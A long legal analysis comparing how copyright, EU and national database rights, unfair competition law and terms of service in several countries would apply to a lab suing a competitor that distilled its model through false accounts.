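The argument does work for text that the staff wrote. If the model repeats a page of the lab's documentation word for word, the lab can claim copyright in that page. A novelist can likewise claim copyright in a passage that the model has memorised from their novel, though that doesn't help the lab. This is presumably why Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, writes that the human authorship rule excludes "most" model outputs from American copyright, rather than all.

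Several other countries reach much the same result through their definitions of a work. German law protects only "personal intellectual creations". Japanese law requires a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments, and Korean law specifies that the thoughts and emotions must be human. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs accepts that someone who uses AI as a tool, with creative intent and a real creative contribution, can be the author of the result. Both a person who collects millions of answers and the lab that developed the model would struggle to meet that standard.

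### Britain's rule for computer-generated works

In the United Kingdom, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works, which have no human author. It treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* takes this to mean, for generative AI, usually the person who typed the prompt. On that reading, a competitor that prompts a frontier model to generate training data would usually be the author of that data.

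The lab could rely on *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), one of the few English cases to apply the section. The High Court held that someone playing a video game of pool hadn't made the arrangements necessary to create the images on screen, because the player had only played the game. If the images were computer-generated works, their author was the person who had devised the game's appearance and rules and written the program. A lab could similarly argue that it, rather than the user, is the author of its model's outputs. The comparison is far from perfect, because a pool player chooses among shots that the designer foresaw, while someone who asks a chatbot for a sorting algorithm or a sonnet largely determines what the answer is about.

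A more serious problem with section 9(3) is that a literary work must also be original. English courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it's hard to see how a text with no human author could pass that test. A looser test for computer-generated works could avoid the problem, but the Act doesn't contain one.

Parliament may abolish section 9(3) before a court has to settle any of this. The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), the government seems likely to remove the protection but has deferred the decision while it monitors developments, so section 9(3) remains in force. RPC calls it a "unique UK right", but LexBlog notes that other jurisdictions have similar provisions. India's Copyright Act, for example, treats the person who causes a computer-generated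 work to be created as its author, and Ireland, an EU member, has a provision modelled on the British one.

### Chinese courts have gone both ways

Of the Chinese cases, the one most helpful to a lab involved text. Tencent's Dreamwriter program wrote stock market reports, and another company copied one onto its website. In 2019 the Nanshan District Court in Shenzhen held that the report was a work under copyright law and that Tencent owned it. The judges found enough human creativity in how Tencent's team selected the data, set the conditions that triggered an article, and chose the templates and the material for training the software. The court awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan.

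The Californian lab could describe its staff in similar terms, but they built a general tool, and a customer decided what to ask it. Tencent's team set Dreamwriter up to write a particular kind of article and then published the result as Tencent's own.

The Beijing Internet Court has twice held that a tool's developer was not the author of its output. In *Feilin v. Baidu* (2019), a law firm had used a legal database to automatically generate a report on film industry litigation. The court held that the report was not a copyrightable work and that neither the software's developer nor its user was its author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the same court protected an image made with Stable Diffusion because Li had chosen and revised the prompts and settings until the picture matched Li's intention. The court recognized Li as the author and awarded Li 500 yuan. It held that the model's designers were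 not authors because they had neither intended to make this picture nor determined its content.

A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, later refused to protect a designer's Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped chairs because the designer couldn't show enough individual creative choice in making them. Judging by these cases, a Chinese court would want evidence of what a person did to each picture or text. A distiller running automated prompts would have little such evidence, and a lab that never looked at the answers would have even less.

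### When a collection of facts is original

A collection can have a copyright of its own even when nothing in it does. Anyone may copy poems from the 1600s, for example, but an anthology editor's choice and ordering of them may be original. A lab might therefore claim the five million answers as a collection. Courts worked out the rules for such claims in cases about telephone directories, fixture lists, television schedules and law reports, and over about twenty years they largely stopped accepting hard work alone as a reason to protect a collection.

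The turning point was *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published an alphabetical directory of its subscribers' names, towns and numbers. Feist wanted to publish a directory for a much larger area, and used Rural's listings after Rural refused to license them. Of the 46,878 entries in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of the identical entries were fakes that Rural had planted to detect copying, much as a lab might watermark its model's outputs.

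In *Feist v. Rural*, Rural proved that its telephone listings had been copied but still lost. The US Supreme Court held that facts can't be copyrighted, and that a collection of facts is protected only if its selection or arrangement is original and at least minimally creative. Rural's alphabetical list of every subscriber didn't qualify. The court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which effort alone could earn copyright. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* applies the same reasoning to AI labs, which may have spent billions of dollars on a model but don't earn copyright through that spending.

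Canada adopted a similar but slightly lower standard. In *Tele-Direct v. American Business Information* (1997), the Federal Court of Appeal denied copyright in the way a Yellow Pages publisher had organised its business listings, because the arrangement was obvious and commonplace. The Supreme Court of Canada then set a general standard in *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which legal publishers sued a law library over its photocopying service. The court considered effort alone too low a bar and creativity too high. It required "skill and judgment" involving more than a mechanical exercise, and said that merely changing a text's font would be too trivial to qualify. The publishers' headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in a judgment) met this standard, but the publishers had no copyright in the judges' own words. The library still won because its copying was fair dealing.

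In *Eastern Book Company v. Modak* (2007), the Supreme Court of India drew heavily on *CCH* but also required a minimum of creativity. Eastern Book Company published edited reports of Supreme Court judgments, and its rivals had used them to make databases on CD-ROM. The court did not protect the corrections, formatting or added citations. But it protected the way the editors had divided the judgments into numbered paragraphs, and their notes on which judges had agreed or dissented, because this work required legal judgement.

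Australian courts granted copyright as a reward for effort for longer, but abandoned that approach in cases that bear closely on AI. In 2002 the Full Federal Court protected Telstra's telephone directories because of the labour and expense of compiling them. The High Court undermined that decision in *IceTV v. Nine Network* (2009). IceTV sold an electronic television guide and checked its predicted schedules against published guides that contained Nine's programme times and titles. The High Court held that IceTV had not taken a substantial part of Nine's schedules. There is hardly more than one way to write that a programme starts at 8.30, so the expression IceTV took had little originality, however much work had gone into Nine's scheduling.

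A year later Telstra lost the copyright it had won in 2002. In *Telstra v. Phone Directories* (2010), the Full Federal Court found that a computer system had done most of the selecting, ordering and laying out of the entries. People had entered and checked data, mostly before the directory took shape, but they had not written the directory itself. Justice Perram compared the system with a plane flying itself on autopilot. The comparison fits a language model even better, since the lab's staff don't enter the contents of an answer at all.

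The Court of Justice settled this question for the European Union in *Football Dataco v. Yahoo* (2012). The organisers of English and Scottish professional football claimed copyright in their fixture lists, which Yahoo had used without a licence. Drawing up the lists under many scheduling rules took staff a great deal of skill and labour. The court held that copyright depends on whether the author made free and creative choices in selecting or arranging the data, not on the skill and labour spent creating it. The ruling overrode the older British practice of protecting databases for the skill and labour in them. The EU rewards investment in databases through a separate right.

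These cases would be difficult for the Californian lab even if its model's answers had human authors. The lab logs every request it receives, so the log is about as selective as Rural's alphabetical list of subscribers. The competitor may have made a real selection, because its staff chose the subjects, designed the prompts and threw out bad answers, but the lab can't sue over a selection that belongs to the competitor. Where a collection does qualify, copyright covers only the selection or arrangement of its contents. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls this protection "thin".

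### Who would own the right

The usual contracts make the lab's position worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have told customers for years that customers own their outputs, and have assigned them whatever rights the company has. The clauses assign these rights only "if any" exist, so they don't show that the rights do exist.

Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs to customers only if they obey its terms. A lab with a similar clause could argue that a competitor who opened accounts under false names never received the rights. That is a decent argument if the lab had rights to begin with, as it would in Britain if a court followed *Nova* and treated the lab as the author. If the person who typed the prompt is the author, the competitor owns the copyright from the start and doesn't need the assignment. In the United States, there is normally no copyright in the outputs to assign.

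If anyone holds copyright in the Claude conversations that SenseTime allegedly bought from data vendors, it is mainly honest customers, who wrote the questions and received any rights in the answers. A lab would need those customers to transfer their rights before it could sue for infringement.

### Whether training a student copies anything

Black-box distillation involves copying, because the distiller stores each of the teacher's answers word for word. Monash Lens argues that distillation copies behaviour rather than text, which is a fair description of the finished student but not of its training data. The same article compares distillation to reverse engineering, which American courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*. In both cases, however, the defendants had copied protected software while studying it, and the judges excused the copying as fair use. If a model's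 answers had copyright, a distiller would also need a fair use defence, unless it had collected only grades from the teacher, which contain no expression to copy.

The finished student model is much harder to challenge under copyright. Hulse and colleagues think the argument that it is a copy or derivative of the teacher is weak, because copyright protects expression, while a model consists largely of numbers and a student's architecture may be entirely different from its teacher's. According to Chambers, no American decision by mid-2026 had directly established copyright in model weights. A lab also can't own a way of answering questions. In *Lotus v. Borland*, an American appeals court treated a program's menu commands as an unprotected method of operation. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that copyright doesn't cover what a program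 does. That case involved a company that had studied a rival's statistical software and written its own program to do the same things.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the best authority for a lab that wants to stop a competitor from training on its text. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and the passage labelled "great" was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's search engine was therefore trained partly on the judgments of Westlaw's human editors, much as a distilled model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model.

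In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the court opinions. He found that for 2,243 of them, the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In 2023 he had largely refused to decide the case without a trial, but the ABA Journal reported that he had changed his mind. He now likened an editor who picks the important point out of an opinion to a sculptor who decides which marble to cut away. He also held that Ross's copying was not fair use.

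On 29 September 2026 the appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judge wrote for the panel that the headnotes had a creative spark and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. The panel ruled against Ross even though the company's search engine never displayed a headnote to anyone.

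Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the Third Circuit misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect words that are practically the only way to express an idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Westlaw tells its editors generally to follow the court's own language. Ross asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court.

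The ruling's reach is also unclear. The panel stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the ruling in other cases almost immediately. Two federal judges in California had found in June 2025 that training large language models on books was transformative and, on the facts before them, fair use. A student model is generative, like the models in the California cases, but it competes directly with the source of its training text, as Ross did. The judge in one of the California cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also treated the downloading of pirated books as a separate wrong, so a lab could try to argue the same about the competitor's use of false accounts.

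A lab would therefore have a respectable case against a distiller's fair use defense, but a court would probably never reach that question, because the lab would first have to show that its model's outputs have copyright. Westlaw's headnotes have copyright because human editors wrote them. If a language model had written them instead, Thomson Reuters would have had great difficulty showing this.

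### The verdict on the invented case

Copyright is territorial. American copyright generally doesn't apply to copying done wholly abroad, as Chambers explains. The competitor stored the answers and trained the student in Shenzhen, so Chinese law governs the copying, while German and Japanese law govern the sales in those countries. The table also covers the other countries, as if the competitor had done its copying there.

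| Country | Does one answer have copyright? | What must a collection show? | Can the lab win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, without a human author | Minimal creativity in selection or arrangement | No |
| Germany (EU) | No, without a personal intellectual creation | Free and creative choices | No |
| United Kingdom | Possibly, under section 9(3) | Its author's own intellectual creation | Only if the lab, not the prompter, is the author |
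| China | Only with proof of a person's creative input | Original selection or arrangement | Unlikely, though the Dreamwriter ruling helps |
| Japan | No, without a person's creative contribution | Creative selection or systematic structure | No |
| Korea | No, without human thoughts or emotions | Creative selection or arrangement | No |
| India | Possibly, for the person who caused its creation | Skill and judgement with some creativity | Unlikely, for much the same reason as in Britain |
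| Canada | Probably not, without a person's skill and judgement | Skill and judgement, not mere effort | Probably not |
| Australia | No, without a human author | Independent intellectual effort by human authors | No |

In China, the lab would rely on the Dreamwriter ruling. The competitor would rely on *Li v. Liu*, in which the court refused to attribute authorship of a user's output to the model's designers. The competitor has the stronger argument because it chose every prompt.

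In Germany the lab would have to show both that the answers have copyright and that the student contains copies of them. It might be able to show the second, because the Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that a model which had memorised song lyrics contained a reproduction of them. The music rights society GEMA had brought that case against OpenAI. A week earlier, the English High Court had found in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the pictures. The Munich reasoning might help a songwriter whose lyrics passed through the teacher into the student, but it doesn't help the lab, which didn't write the lyrics and has no copyright in the teacher's other answers.

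The lab's position is even weaker in Japan. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act permits copying for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. So even if a teacher model's answer qualified as a work, the lab might have no claim over its use in training. Nor does a student model copy the teacher's expression merely by answering customers as the teacher would have.

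## Whether database rights and data competition rules cover a set of outputs

Some countries protect data that has no author. The European Union and the United Kingdom give a right to whoever invests in building a database, and Korea has a similar right. Japan, Korea and China also forbid certain unfair ways of taking a competitor's data. The United States has no database right, as Chambers notes, so American lawyers rely on contracts, trade secrets and state misappropriation law. India, Canada and Australia have no database right either.

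### What the database would be

The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) created the sui generis ("of its own kind") database right, which lasts 15 years and requires no originality. Under Article 7, someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of those contents.

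The right is based on investment, but even a lab that has spent billions of dollars on a model must first identify a database. Article 1 defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials, arranged systematically or methodically, that people can access individually. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the EU that each item must be informative by itself and that there must be some technical means of finding it.

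The model's weights don't fit this definition. A single weight is a number that means nothing to a reader by itself, so nobody can look up a fact such as the capital of Australia in it. The answers the model could give don't fit either, because an answer doesn't exist until someone sends the prompt. A telephone directory, by contrast, contains a subscriber's number even if nobody looks it up.

The lab's log is a better candidate for a database. Each entry pairs a prompt with an answer and makes sense without the others, and the lab's staff can search for it by account or time. But the competitor never had access to the log. It received each answer as the model produced it and compiled the answers into its own file, which is the clearest example of a database here.

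### Why creating answers doesn't count as obtaining them

Even if a court accepts the log as a database, the lab must show the right kind of investment. The leading case is *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*. The Board ran British horse racing and kept a large database of horses, owners and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, listed the runners in each race on its betting site, taking them from newspapers and a subscription service that drew on the Board's data.

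The Court of Justice of the European Communities (2004) explains in a press release on this case and three about football fixtures that investment in "obtaining" means the resources used to seek out and collect existing materials, not the resources used to create them. The Board's spending on deciding which horses would run in which race therefore didn't count. The football leagues also lost because they had created the fixtures themselves.

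The database cost about £4 million a year and occupied about 80 employees. When the case went back to England, the Board's barrister, Peter Prescott, argued that the rule did not apply because the Board had merely gathered information. Owners phoned in to say which races they wanted their horses to enter, and staff typed this up and checked it. Lord Justice Jacob rejected this argument in the Court of Appeal (*British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd*, 2005). He looked at the final list rather than the steps that led to it. Only the Board could issue an official list of runners, so the list was new information and not a collection of existing material.

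An AI lab could make Prescott's argument on a much larger scale. Its model learned from text that the lab gathered from the web at great expense, so perhaps each answer only passes on what the lab collected. Lord Justice Jacob's reply works here too, because the model composed the answers in the log. The lab may have invested in "obtaining" its training data, but the competitor extracted none of that data except any passages the teacher had memorised and repeated.

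The money a lab spends on checking answers adds little to its claim to a database right. "Verification" covers the cost of monitoring whether a database's contents are accurate, when the maker collects them and later. It excludes checks made while someone is creating the contents, so the Board got no credit for verifying that a horse was eligible to run. The people who rate a model's draft answers during training work before the answers in the log exist. A filter that screens an answer before the customer sees it is part of producing the answer. Staff who search the log for misuse are not checking whether the answers are correct.

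"Presentation" means arranging the contents and making them individually accessible. The lab pays to store and index its log, and the Court of Justice accepts that someone who creates data can still qualify for the database right through a separate, substantial investment in the database. But the log costs very little compared with the model, and the competitor did not use the index.

### Whether the competitor took a substantial part

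Extraction is in principle the easiest element to satisfy, because the directive covers any transfer to another medium "by any means or in any form", and the Court of Justice has interpreted this broadly. A transfer can count as extraction even if the maker has already made the data public or let someone else distribute it. If labs did have a right in their logs, buying their customers' conversations from a data vendor could still infringe it.

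The amount taken is a bigger problem for the lab, because a court compares it with the size of the whole database. If the Californian lab answers 500 million prompts a week, the competitor's five million answers are 1% of one week's log. A small part can still be substantial if it represents a large investment, but only investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting that part counts. The lab could argue that the relevant database is just the answers it sent to the false accounts, so the competitor took all of it. It would then have to prove a substantial investment in that collection, and it made none beyond running the model.

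The directive also restricts repeated and systematic taking of small parts of a database. William Hill took small amounts of data for every race, but the Court of Justice found no infringement because these takings together could never have rebuilt the Board's database or a substantial part of it. A distiller wants to reproduce the teacher's abilities and has no interest in rebuilding its log.

In 2021, *CV-Online* added another requirement for enforcing the database right. CV-Online ran a Latvian website with a database of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied and indexed advertisements from several such sites, then linked its users to the originals. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this was both extraction and reuse, but that CV-Online could forbid it only if the copying endangered the company's chance of recouping its investment in the database. The judges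 wanted to balance the database maker's interest against that of competitors who create new products from the same information. Derclaye and Husovec write in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0* that the judgment changes the course of the right.

A lab would have to show that it might not recoup the cost of its log, because that is the investment the directive protects. It could easily show that a cheap student model takes customers from it, but the loss of income that would have paid for training its own model would not count.

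Selling the student model in Germany adds little to the lab's case. In *Football Dataco v. Sportradar* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a company can infringe the database right in a member state by sending data there from a server abroad, if it targets users in that state. So the competitor couldn't avoid liability just by keeping its servers in Shenzhen. But it would have to be sending German customers a substantial part of the lab's database, and the student model normally writes new answers.

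### Who is eligible

Even if the lab passed all these tests, Article 11 would exclude it, because the right belongs only to nationals and residents of the EU and to companies formed under a member state's law. Such a company must also have its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. If it has only its registered office there, its operations must have a genuine and continuing link with the economy of a member state. The Council can make agreements that extend the right to databases from other countries, but a Californian company can't claim it just by selling to customers in the EU.

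An American lab might try to claim the database right through an Irish subsidiary. A recital in the directive defines the maker of a database as the person who takes the initiative and the risk of investing, and it excludes subcontractors. A subsidiary that only sells access to its parent's model would have trouble meeting that definition. A lab actually based in Paris would meet it, but its claim would still fail the investment requirement.

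The UK kept the database right after leaving the EU, but the UK Government's *The Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997* (1997) now require the maker to have the necessary connection to the United Kingdom or the Isle of Man. According to the UK Government's guidance, *Sui generis database rights*, the UK and the EU still recognise each other's rights that existed before 1 January 2021. For databases made since then, a London lab has no right in the EU and a Paris lab has none in the UK. A Californian lab has no right in either.

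The EU narrowed the right again in the Data Act, which mainly governs data from smart devices. Under Article 43, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter X- Sui generis right under Directive 96/9/EC (Art. 43)*, the database right doesn't apply to data that comes from a connected product, such as a car or a thermostat, or from a related service. A distiller might quote the phrase "other machine-generated data" from the accompanying explanation, in DATUREX's *Recital 112*, against a lab. But the same recital leaves the right intact for data outside the act's scope, and an ordinary chatbot on a website is neither a connected product nor part of one. The act does cover virtual assistants when they interact with such products, so a model that controls a customer's heating could fall under Article 43.

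The European Union's Data Act also has a rule a little like a ban on distillation. Manufacturers must give users the data that their devices generate, but users can't use it to develop a competing connected product. European legislators haven't written a similar rule for language models.

### Whether the distiller is the maker

The competitor has a better claim than the lab to be a maker. It decided to build the collection, designed the prompts, paid for the accounts and took the risk that the data would be useless. If it also tested the code the teacher wrote, or compared the answers with known solutions, it spent money verifying material it had already collected.

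It is harder to say whether the competitor also "obtained" the answers. They came from someone else's system, much as a directory publisher's entries come from subscribers. But they didn't exist before the competitor asked for them, so a court might say that the competitor had commissioned new material rather than sought out existing material. The cost of cleaning and checking five million answers could make up for that, depending on how much work the competitor did.

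Like the lab, the Shenzhen company is ineligible under Article 11. The article wouldn't exclude a distiller in Munich, which could collect a teacher's answers in breach of the teacher's terms of use and then perhaps sue anyone who copied the collection. The directive doesn't expressly require a database's maker to have obtained its data honestly. But it leaves other people's existing rights and contracts intact, so the Munich company's database right would be no defence if the teacher's owner sued it for breach of contract.

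A lab that has no database right because its outputs fall outside the directive can write stricter contract terms than a lab whose outputs fall within it. The directive voids any contract term that stops a lawful user of a publicly available database from taking insubstantial parts of it. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a flight-price comparison website, the Court of Justice held that this restriction applies only to databases that the directive protects.

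### German law on unfair imitation

Article 13 of the directive leaves national unfair competition law in place, and German law gives the lab a more promising argument. Section 4(3) of the German Act against Unfair Competition forbids a company from offering an imitation of a competitor's product or service if it dishonestly obtained the knowledge or documents needed for the imitation. Opening accounts under false names to collect the answers looks dishonest. The lab also wouldn't have to show that any copying took place in Germany, because the competitor offers the student there.

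The competitor would answer that German law generally permits imitation, that the lab has a claim only if the student imitates distinctive features of its service, and that answering questions well isn't distinctive. The lab would have a better case if the student shared the teacher's unusual style and characteristic mistakes. German courts don't appear to have applied the section to a distilled model.

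### Japan's shared data with limited access

Since July 2019, Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has protected what its official translation calls "shared data with limited access". To qualify for protection, a business must have accumulated a significant amount of technical or business information, manage it electronically, and supply it to specific persons in the course of business. The rule was meant for data such as detailed maps for self-driving cars, which a company sells to many subscribers and so can't easily keep as a trade secret.

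Several parts of the definition favor the lab. Millions of customers can still be "specific persons" if they need an account and a password. The act forbids acquiring protected data by fraud or other wrongful means, which probably covers using false names. It also forbids some misuse by people who received the data honestly but use it for wrongful gain and in breach of a duty about how to handle it.

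The lab would have trouble showing that it had accumulated the data it supplies. A map company has the map before a subscriber downloads it, but the lab generates a new answer each time. The lab does accumulate a log, but it doesn't supply the log to customers. If the lab runs a free version of its chatbot, the competitor could also try to rely on an exception for data identical to information that the public can use free of charge.

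Even a successful claim might not stop sales of the student model. Japan's economy ministry says in its guidelines that selling something developed from protected data, including a trained model, isn't unfair competition once the product has become different from the data itself. In the invented case, the competitor collected the answers and trained the student model in Shenzhen, and only the finished model reached Osaka.

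Japanese courts have occasionally protected data through ordinary tort law. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court held a company liable for copying a rival's database of car specifications, although the database had no copyright. But the defendant had copied the entries themselves into a competing product, and in 2011 the Supreme Court took a narrow view of tort claims over material that copyright doesn't protect.

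### Korea's three possible claims

Korea's Copyright Act gives a database right to anyone who has invested substantially in making a database or in updating, verifying or supplementing its contents. The right lasts only five years. The Seoul High Court used it in 2017 to stop the recruitment site Saramin from copying job listings from its rival JobKorea.

The Korean statute mentions investment in producing the database, so a lab could argue that Korean law doesn't exclude the cost of creating data as strictly as EU law does. The lab would still need to show that its outputs form a database and that someone copied a substantial part of it. Foreign producers qualify for protection only through a treaty that Korea has joined, so an American lab would also have to find one that covers database producers.

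Korea's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has contained a separate data clause since April 2022. Like the Japanese rule, it covers information that a business accumulates in large amounts, manages electronically and provides to specific persons. It takes its definition of data from another Korean law, which includes information generated by software, so machine-written answers are not excluded. The clause forbids people without authority from acquiring such data by deception or improper access, and forbids authorised users from exploiting it for improper gain. The lab would again have to persuade a court that it had accumulated the answers in order to provide them.

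A general clause in the same act avoids that difficulty. It forbids a business to use the results of someone else's substantial investment or effort in a way that violates fair commercial practice. In 2022, the Supreme Court acquitted staff of a hotel-booking company who had scraped another booking company's listings, partly because prosecutors hadn't shown that they had copied a substantial part of the database. In the civil case, the courts still ordered the company to pay 1 billion won under the general clause. Under that clause, the lab could argue that its investment produced the model's abilities and not just a set of answers.

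### China's data clause

China revised its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025, and the changes took effect on 15 October. The new third paragraph of Article 13 forbids a business from using fraud, coercion, evasion of technical controls or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms that business and disrupts competition. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), which translates the whole law, notes that the law gives no guidance on distillation.

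Feng, Deng and Xue (2026) explain in *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act* that courts are likely to require a claimant to control the data, have a lawful source for it and have invested enough to gain a competitive interest in it. Because the clause protects control rather than ownership, a lab that has assigned any rights in its outputs to customers can still use the clause for the outputs it holds in its log.

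False accounts would be the lab's best evidence of improper means. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which an information company sold access to data from the social network Weibo, which it had obtained by disguising its software as many different Weibo users. The Guangdong High People's Court found this improper. The competitor in the invented case did much the same thing, but it asked a model to write new text, while the information company took posts and other data that Weibo already held.

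The competitor could cite another case from the same article, in which a cloud gaming service collected data from players of another company's game with the players' consent. The Guangzhou Internet Court found no unfair competition because the players had taken the leading role in producing the data and the service hadn't broken through the game company's protections or interfered with its operations. A distiller also takes a leading role in producing the answers, because it writes all the prompts. But unlike the gaming service, a distiller that uses thousands of false accounts gets around the lab's protections.

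The clause also has unwritten limits. Feng and colleagues report legal scholar Kong Xiangjun's view that taking data shouldn't be unlawful if it doesn't substantially replace the holder's business. They also warn against treating every breach of a platform's restrictions as illegal, since that would let platforms alone decide who may use data. A university that collects a few thousand answers could rely on these arguments more easily than a company that sells a rival model built from five million.

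### The Beijing ruling on a copied model

China also has the closest thing to a precedent on copied AI models. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turned a user's face into a comic-book character in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike released a very similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued, asking for more than 5 million yuan.

Douyin had paid artists to draw characters and trained its model on the drawings together with the corresponding images of real people. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court compared Douyin's model with Yiruike's and found their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers (the parts that pick out visual patterns) nearly identical. Yiruike failed to show any substantial difference. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld the ruling for Douyin under Article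 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not under copyright law. Article 2 requires businesses to compete honestly and respect business ethics.

The Supreme People's Court later chose the ruling as a model for other judges. According to its summary in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the judges inferred copying by considering whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the two models were internally, and whether Yiruike had evidence of developing its own. Since it had none, they concluded that it had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly. It had thereby saved the cost of drawing the training images and training a model, and then competed for the same users.

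That reasoning would apply to someone who stole a language model's weights and sold the model under a new name. Black-box distillation differs on the point that decided the case, because the Shenzhen competitor never had the teacher's parameters. A comparison of the two models would therefore show no copied layers. The competitor could also produce records of its own training runs, which Yiruike could not do.

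The judges also objected that Yiruike had avoided the cost of development and used the savings to take Douyin's users, and a lab could make the same objection to a distiller. But companies constantly save money by learning from rivals' products, and unfair competition law doesn't generally forbid it. The lab would have to show that its competitor had violated the accepted ethics of the AI industry. The competitor could quote its own government, which, according to CSET, has called distillation widespread in both China and the United States. The lab would do better to argue that using false accounts is unethical even if distillation isn't.

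No court in these countries seems to have ruled on distillation itself by early December 2026. On 9 September China's top court published nine more model cases on unfair competition. MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct* (2026) describes them as covering AI-generated content, platform workarounds and other new practices. A case about platform workarounds might help a lab whose competitor evaded a regional block, but only on the question of how the competitor gained access.

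### What the lab could use

The table applies each rule to the invented lab. For Korea and the United Kingdom, the assumption is that the competitor collected the answers and sold the student model in that country.

| Rule | What the lab must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU database right | An eligible European maker, investment in more than creating the data, and a substantial taking that endangers the investment | Fails on eligibility and investment |
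| UK database right | Much the same, with a British maker | Fails for the same reasons |
| German law on unfair imitation | An imitation of a distinctive service, based on dishonestly obtained knowledge | Untested, but arguable |
| Japan: shared data with limited access | Data accumulated for supply to specific persons, and wrongful acquisition or use | Probably fails, and wouldn't normally stop sales of the student |
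| Korea: database producer's right | A treaty that covers the lab, substantial investment, and copying of a substantial part | Probably fails |
| Korea: data clause | Data accumulated for supply to specific persons, and improper acquisition or use | Doubtful |
| Korea: general clause | Unfair use of the results of the lab's investment | Arguable |
| China: Article 13 data clause | Lawfully held data, improper means, and harm to the lab and to competition | Arguable, with good evidence of improper means |
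| China: Article 2 | A competitive interest, a breach of business ethics, and harm | Arguable, but goes beyond the Beijing ruling |

So the European database right doesn't help the Californian lab, though it seems designed for this kind of dispute. The lab's best claim is in the competitor's own country, China, where foreign companies can win such cases. In another of the model cases that China IP Law Update translates, a New Zealand diagnostics company won 1.8 million yuan after a former employee took its trade secrets to Wuhan.

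The lab would still have to explain how the competitor harmed competition in China. If the lab doesn't offer its model there, as several American labs don't, it has no Chinese customers to lose, and the student model's sales in Munich and Osaka would be a weak basis for a claim about the Chinese market. Article 40 extends the law to some conduct abroad, but its purpose is to protect the Chinese market and Chinese businesses and consumers.

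The lab may also recover less money than it expects. Feng and colleagues write that a court can award up to 5 million yuan when the loss is hard to calculate, but Article 22, as China IP Law Update translates it, allows such awards only for misleading branding and trade secret violations. Under the data clause, the lab would therefore have to prove its actual loss or the competitor's profit from the answers, which would require working out how much of the student model's success came from the teacher. Regulators can also order the competitor to stop and can fine it up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases.

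## Whether contract, trade secret and computer access law stop a distiller

Even if a lab doesn't own its model's answers, it can sue a distiller that may have obtained them by breaking a contract, taking a trade secret by improper means, or accessing a computer system without authorization. Most of the relevant cases are American, and both OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law for customers outside Europe.

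### What customers promise

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* both forbid using outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid customers to resell access without approval or to help anyone else do these things.

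The differences in wording could decide a case. A company that collects answers for its own use and only later decides to train a rival model on them breaks OpenAI's clause, which covers what customers do with outputs. Under Anthropic's clause, the company could argue that it had accessed Claude for another purpose. None of the clauses defines competing. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its letters probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but the Shenzhen company in the invented case sells a rival model and would find it hard to deny that it competes.

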